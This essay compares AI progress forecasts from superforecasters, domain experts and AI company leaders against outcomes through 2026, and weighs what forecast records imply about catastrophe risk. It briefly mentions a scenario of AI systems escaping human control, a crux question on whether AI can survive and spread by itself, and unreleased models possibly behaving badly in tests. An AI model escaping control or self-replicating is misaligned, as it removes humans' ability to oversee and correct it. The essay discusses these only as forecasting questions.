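|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
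| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Dividing one column by the other gives a likelihood ratio for each result, between 2.2 and 3.7 in the experts' favour. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would give about 65 to 1. But all four happened because language models improved faster than expected, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. A novice who started with no idea which group understood AI progress better should now be at least 75% sure that the experts did, but nowhere near the 98% that four independent results would justify.

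The experts' advantage may come from expecting fast progress in their own field, which happened in AI, rather than from a general forecasting skill. In climate technology, experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts' median forecast had been $3.50 and the superforecasters' $4.50.

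The institute also found that the more accurate participants were neither more nor less worried about catastrophe by 2100; the correlations between accuracy and estimates of each long-term risk were all close to zero. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, interviewed the institute's research director, who had already predicted a muddled outcome. He had found that the people most and least worried about AI gave similar forecasts for the next few years, so the accuracy of those forecasts can't show which group is right.

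Karger and colleagues offer the unflattering explanation that the worried camp made extreme forecasts only about the distant future, where nobody could soon prove them wrong. The scores also fit a reply that someone who fears AI could make, which is that the danger begins only when AI passes some level of ability, so nothing unusual should have happened by 2025.

The experts were also an unusual group. According to readers' comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and about half of the experts dropped out.

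### Eighteen months that went faster than expected

Benjamin Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers and steers many of them towards work on AI risk. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts were closer but still expected progress to be too slow. The overestimates came mostly from the leaders of AI companies and were slight.

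| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
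| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers in late 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts were higher than most people's but still far too low on both tests. The mathematics result surprised nearly everyone. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who expected it. He predicted in July 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians would probably emerge within a year. Gary Marcus called the idea "pure fantasy". Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that as late as the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year.

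Some of the most accurate forecasts came from people who are very worried about AI. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 whose lead writers included the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, describes AI systems automating AI research and then escaping human control. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. The scenario underestimated revenue, however. It projected that the largest AI company would be taking in $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was taking in about $65 billion.

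Both scorecards come from people grading their own work. Todd's reputation is also at stake. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and many readers accused him of falling for hype, so he benefits if nearly everyone turns out to have been too cautious. He also chose which forecasts to count. But he reports his failures, including a forecast of a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, and anyone can check the benchmark scores.

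### Scorecards that reach the opposite verdict

Others who track AI forecasts have found that prominent forecasters expected too much. The 4 September 2026 issue of AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* counted five settled predictions, only one of which had come true. The four failures included Amodei's claim that AI would soon write 90% of code, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. In *2025 in AI predictions*, jessicata found that most predictions for 2025 had overestimated progress.

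Some of the disagreement comes from whose predictions are included. The ledger records the most prominent predictions, and people seldom become famous for predicting that little will happen next year. jessicata acknowledges this selection effect. Todd used surveys and panels, where everyone answers the same question, including people with cautious or dull opinions.

Deadlines matter as much. Suppose a company leader predicts that AI will pass a test within six months, surveyed researchers predict five years, and AI passes it after 15 months. A record that only marks claims true or false at their deadlines would count the leader's forecast as false and may leave out the survey. But the leader was wrong by nine months and the researchers by almost four years, so someone deciding whether to prepare for such AI would have done much better to listen to the leader.

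Todd's method has the opposite weakness, because it catches underestimates more easily than overestimates. In October 2026, he scored forecasts for the end of that year. Forecasts that had already been exceeded were clearly too low, but those that looked too high still had two months to come true. For example, he suspects that his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may be too high, but nobody could mark it wrong yet.

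When a forecast is vague, the grader has to decide how to test it. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training them. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as a failure because the number of American radiologists grew. That growth refutes his advice about training but doesn't show how well the software reads scans. Similarly, jessicata marked Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code false "in the relevant sense", arguing that the number of lines is a poor measure of programming, but a commenter thought Amodei probably did mean lines of code.

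The one success in the ledger shows another problem with marking forecasts true or false. It is a bet Yudkowsky won against Paul Christiano that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky had given this a probability of at least 16%, and Christiano 8%. Yudkowsky deserves credit for the higher estimate, but he never said it would probably happen.

The two kinds of scorecard also tend to cover different subjects. Todd's clearest examples are about tests and revenue, while the failed forecasts in the ledger are mostly about AI replacing people at work. Todd agrees that AI had not yet greatly affected employment or economic growth, and says most forecasters had expected this. Company leaders have therefore been better at predicting what AI can do than how quickly employers will use it. Their investors care about both, so a general tendency to exaggerate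 wouldn't explain the difference.

### Why an interested forecaster can be right

AI companies benefit when people expect rapid progress, and progress has been rapid. Their leaders could have been right about this in several ways without being unusually wise or honest.

People at AI companies may have been optimistic about the companies' methods before they had a stake in them. Fortune (2025) quotes Sean O hEigeartaigh, who directs an AI research programme at Cambridge, as saying that people who are optimistic about current methods are more likely to go and work at the companies using them. If the optimists were right about the methods, the companies ended up with many employees who were right.

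Company leaders also see models months before outsiders do, so when one of them forecasts what AI will do in six months, they may partly be describing a model that already exists. This is a good reason to give more weight to leaders' short-range claims, but it gives them little advantage in predicting the next decade. Early access could also help them judge danger if unreleased models behave badly in tests, but outsiders would then have to trust the leaders' account of what happened.

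Leaders can also make their forecasts come true. A chief executive who predicts a larger model next year can order the computers needed to train it. Nobody has that kind of control over whether a catastrophe happens, and a leader who expected one would presumably try to prevent it.

Finally, people who tend to predict fast progress look like good forecasters when progress is fast, just as someone who always tells clients to buy shares looks skilled while the market rises. Most of the accurate AI forecasts of 2025 and 2026 depended on the same trend continuing, so they don't show how well the optimists would do in a slowdown.

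Forecasters can make mistakes by assuming that companies will follow their interests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, three quarters of whom thought there was more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. Their forecasts were nearly exact for two of five tests of AI skill. On a test of hacking ability, however, their median forecast for the best model's score was 62%, and the actual score was 82%. Many had reasoned that companies would not want to report high scores because these would attract scrutiny.

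Superforecasters have a stake in this debate too, though a less obvious one. Good Judgment sells their forecasts, and its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues against the idea that AI is about to replace them. According to Alexander, AI forecasters equalled or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions by November 2026. The firm's stake may have encouraged it to expect slow progress in AI forecasting, but it hardly explains why superforecasters underestimated AI's ability in mathematics.

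### From test scores to catastrophe

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews wrote that effective altruists were wasting their attention on speculative fears about AI. In *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot*, he now says it is extremely obvious that he was wrong. The people he criticised had disagreed about the details, but they had taken seriously the possibility that AI would be a huge deal. Their record removes one common reason for ignoring them, that powerful AI sounded like science fiction, but it doesn't show that they are right about what powerful AI will do.

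The chance of a catastrophe from advanced AI by 2100 is the chance that such AI arrives by then, multiplied by the chance that it leads to catastrophe if it does. Both sides in the 2023 adversarial collaboration put the chance of arrival at about 90%, so they disagreed almost entirely about the chance of catastrophe if advanced AI arrives, which the sceptics put at roughly 0.13% and the concerned at roughly 23%. If events convinced the sceptics that advanced AI was certain to arrive by 2100, that alone would raise their forecast of catastrophe from 0.12% to 0.13%.

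The sceptics expected AI to change the world slowly and placed most of its danger after 2100. They gave a 7.6% chance of some very bad outcome before then and a 30% chance over a thousand years. Most of them were superforecasters, the group that has underestimated AI the most. If a quarter of the danger they placed after 2100 belongs in this century, their 7.6% becomes about 13%. So if they are wrong about speed, they have reason to worry more about this century, even if they are right about everything else.

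It is uncertain whether forecasting skill carries over to these questions. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser that found no good data on whether people who forecast the near future well can also forecast the distant future. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) calls forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the aim of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback is slow and nobody has found good short-term substitutes for the outcomes that matter.

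A legislator also needs to know how much a given law would change the risk, which requires predicting what would happen both with and without it. Alexander reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on "if this happens, then what?" questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. He thinks researchers now need to learn how forecasting success declines as questions become less conventional. There is no reason to assume that human forecasters don't also do worse on such questions.

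One question in the survey that Epoch AI analysed came closer to measuring danger. Forecasters estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" by the end of 2025. The median forecaster, though worried about AI in general, gave this a 30% chance, and it happened. Many had doubted that models would give much practical help to people without expert training. This is one of the few settled questions about risk, and the more alarming outcome occurred. But one event happening after being given a 30% chance is weak evidence of poor forecasting, and a company's risk rating doesn't measure actual harm. The same people expected public concern about technology to grow much faster than it did.

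### Six months means six to eighteen

According to Todd, people would have "done pretty well" if they had expected what company leaders said would happen in six months to take six to 18 months instead. This rule of thumb is more useful than just believing leaders less, because listeners can keep the prediction and change the date.

It is unclear how to apply the rule to longer forecasts. A delay of up to 12 months on a six-month forecast could mean that leaders are up to a year late, or that things take up to three times as long as they say. In 2025 Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI", with intellectual abilities matching those of Nobel Prize winners, in late 2026 or early 2027. It should arrive by early 2028 if leaders are at most a year late, but might not come until about 2031 if everything takes up to three times as long. The difference matters to a government planning to train inspectors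 or rewrite its employment laws.

The rule also comes from a period when most predictions about AI ability eventually came true. It can correct the date of a prediction that comes true, but it can't identify the predictions that won't. When Amodei warned in September 2026 that AI agents might take over the internet in six months to a year, a reader could use the rule to stretch "six months" to March 2028. But he said only that this might happen, and none of Todd's examples test how often leaders are right when they warn of disaster. Leaders may also start naming earlier dates if they learn that everyone triples them.

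### What forecasts due by 2030 could settle

The next large group of tournament questions will be resolved in 2030. A question is worth waiting for if the two camps gave it different probabilities and its answer bears on the danger from AI, but few questions meet both conditions.

One forecasting question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that human-level AI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%, so a yes would favour the experts by nine to one. A no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to one, since nearly everyone expected a no. The answer depends on Bostrom's word, and he has a status stake in it because he wrote a well-known book on the dangers of superintelligent AI. The share of people in rich countries who are in work and the share of American output that comes from software are better measures of whether employers are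 using AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute lists both among the questions due in 2030.

The forecast most relevant to catastrophe concerns the leading crux from the 2023 adversarial collaboration, which is whether METR or a similar evaluator will find that AI can survive and spread by itself. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics as a group gave this about a 1% chance, but would raise their forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. A positive finding would therefore greatly surprise the sceptics on a question they agreed in advance was important.

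AI leaders' own deadlines will test Todd's rule. Besides Anthropic's date, jessicata lists Altman's prediction that human-level AI would probably arrive during Trump's term, which ends in January 2029, and Hassabis's 2025 prediction that it was three to five years away. Hassabis's forecast is much easier to check than Altman's because he also named a test, that AI should be able to invent an important new conjecture, as Riemann did, rather than just prove an existing one.

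The passing of time also tests people who expect disaster soon. If one forecaster gave a 50% chance of catastrophe by 2030 and another gave 1%, reaching 2031 safely would favour the second by about two to one. But many worried experts expect the danger to come later. If an expert gave a 5% chance by 2030 and 50% by 2100, reaching 2031 safely would barely count against them, because the forecaster who gave 1% considered that outcome only about 1.04 times as likely. Such experts could make their views easier to test by saying now what they expect to see first.
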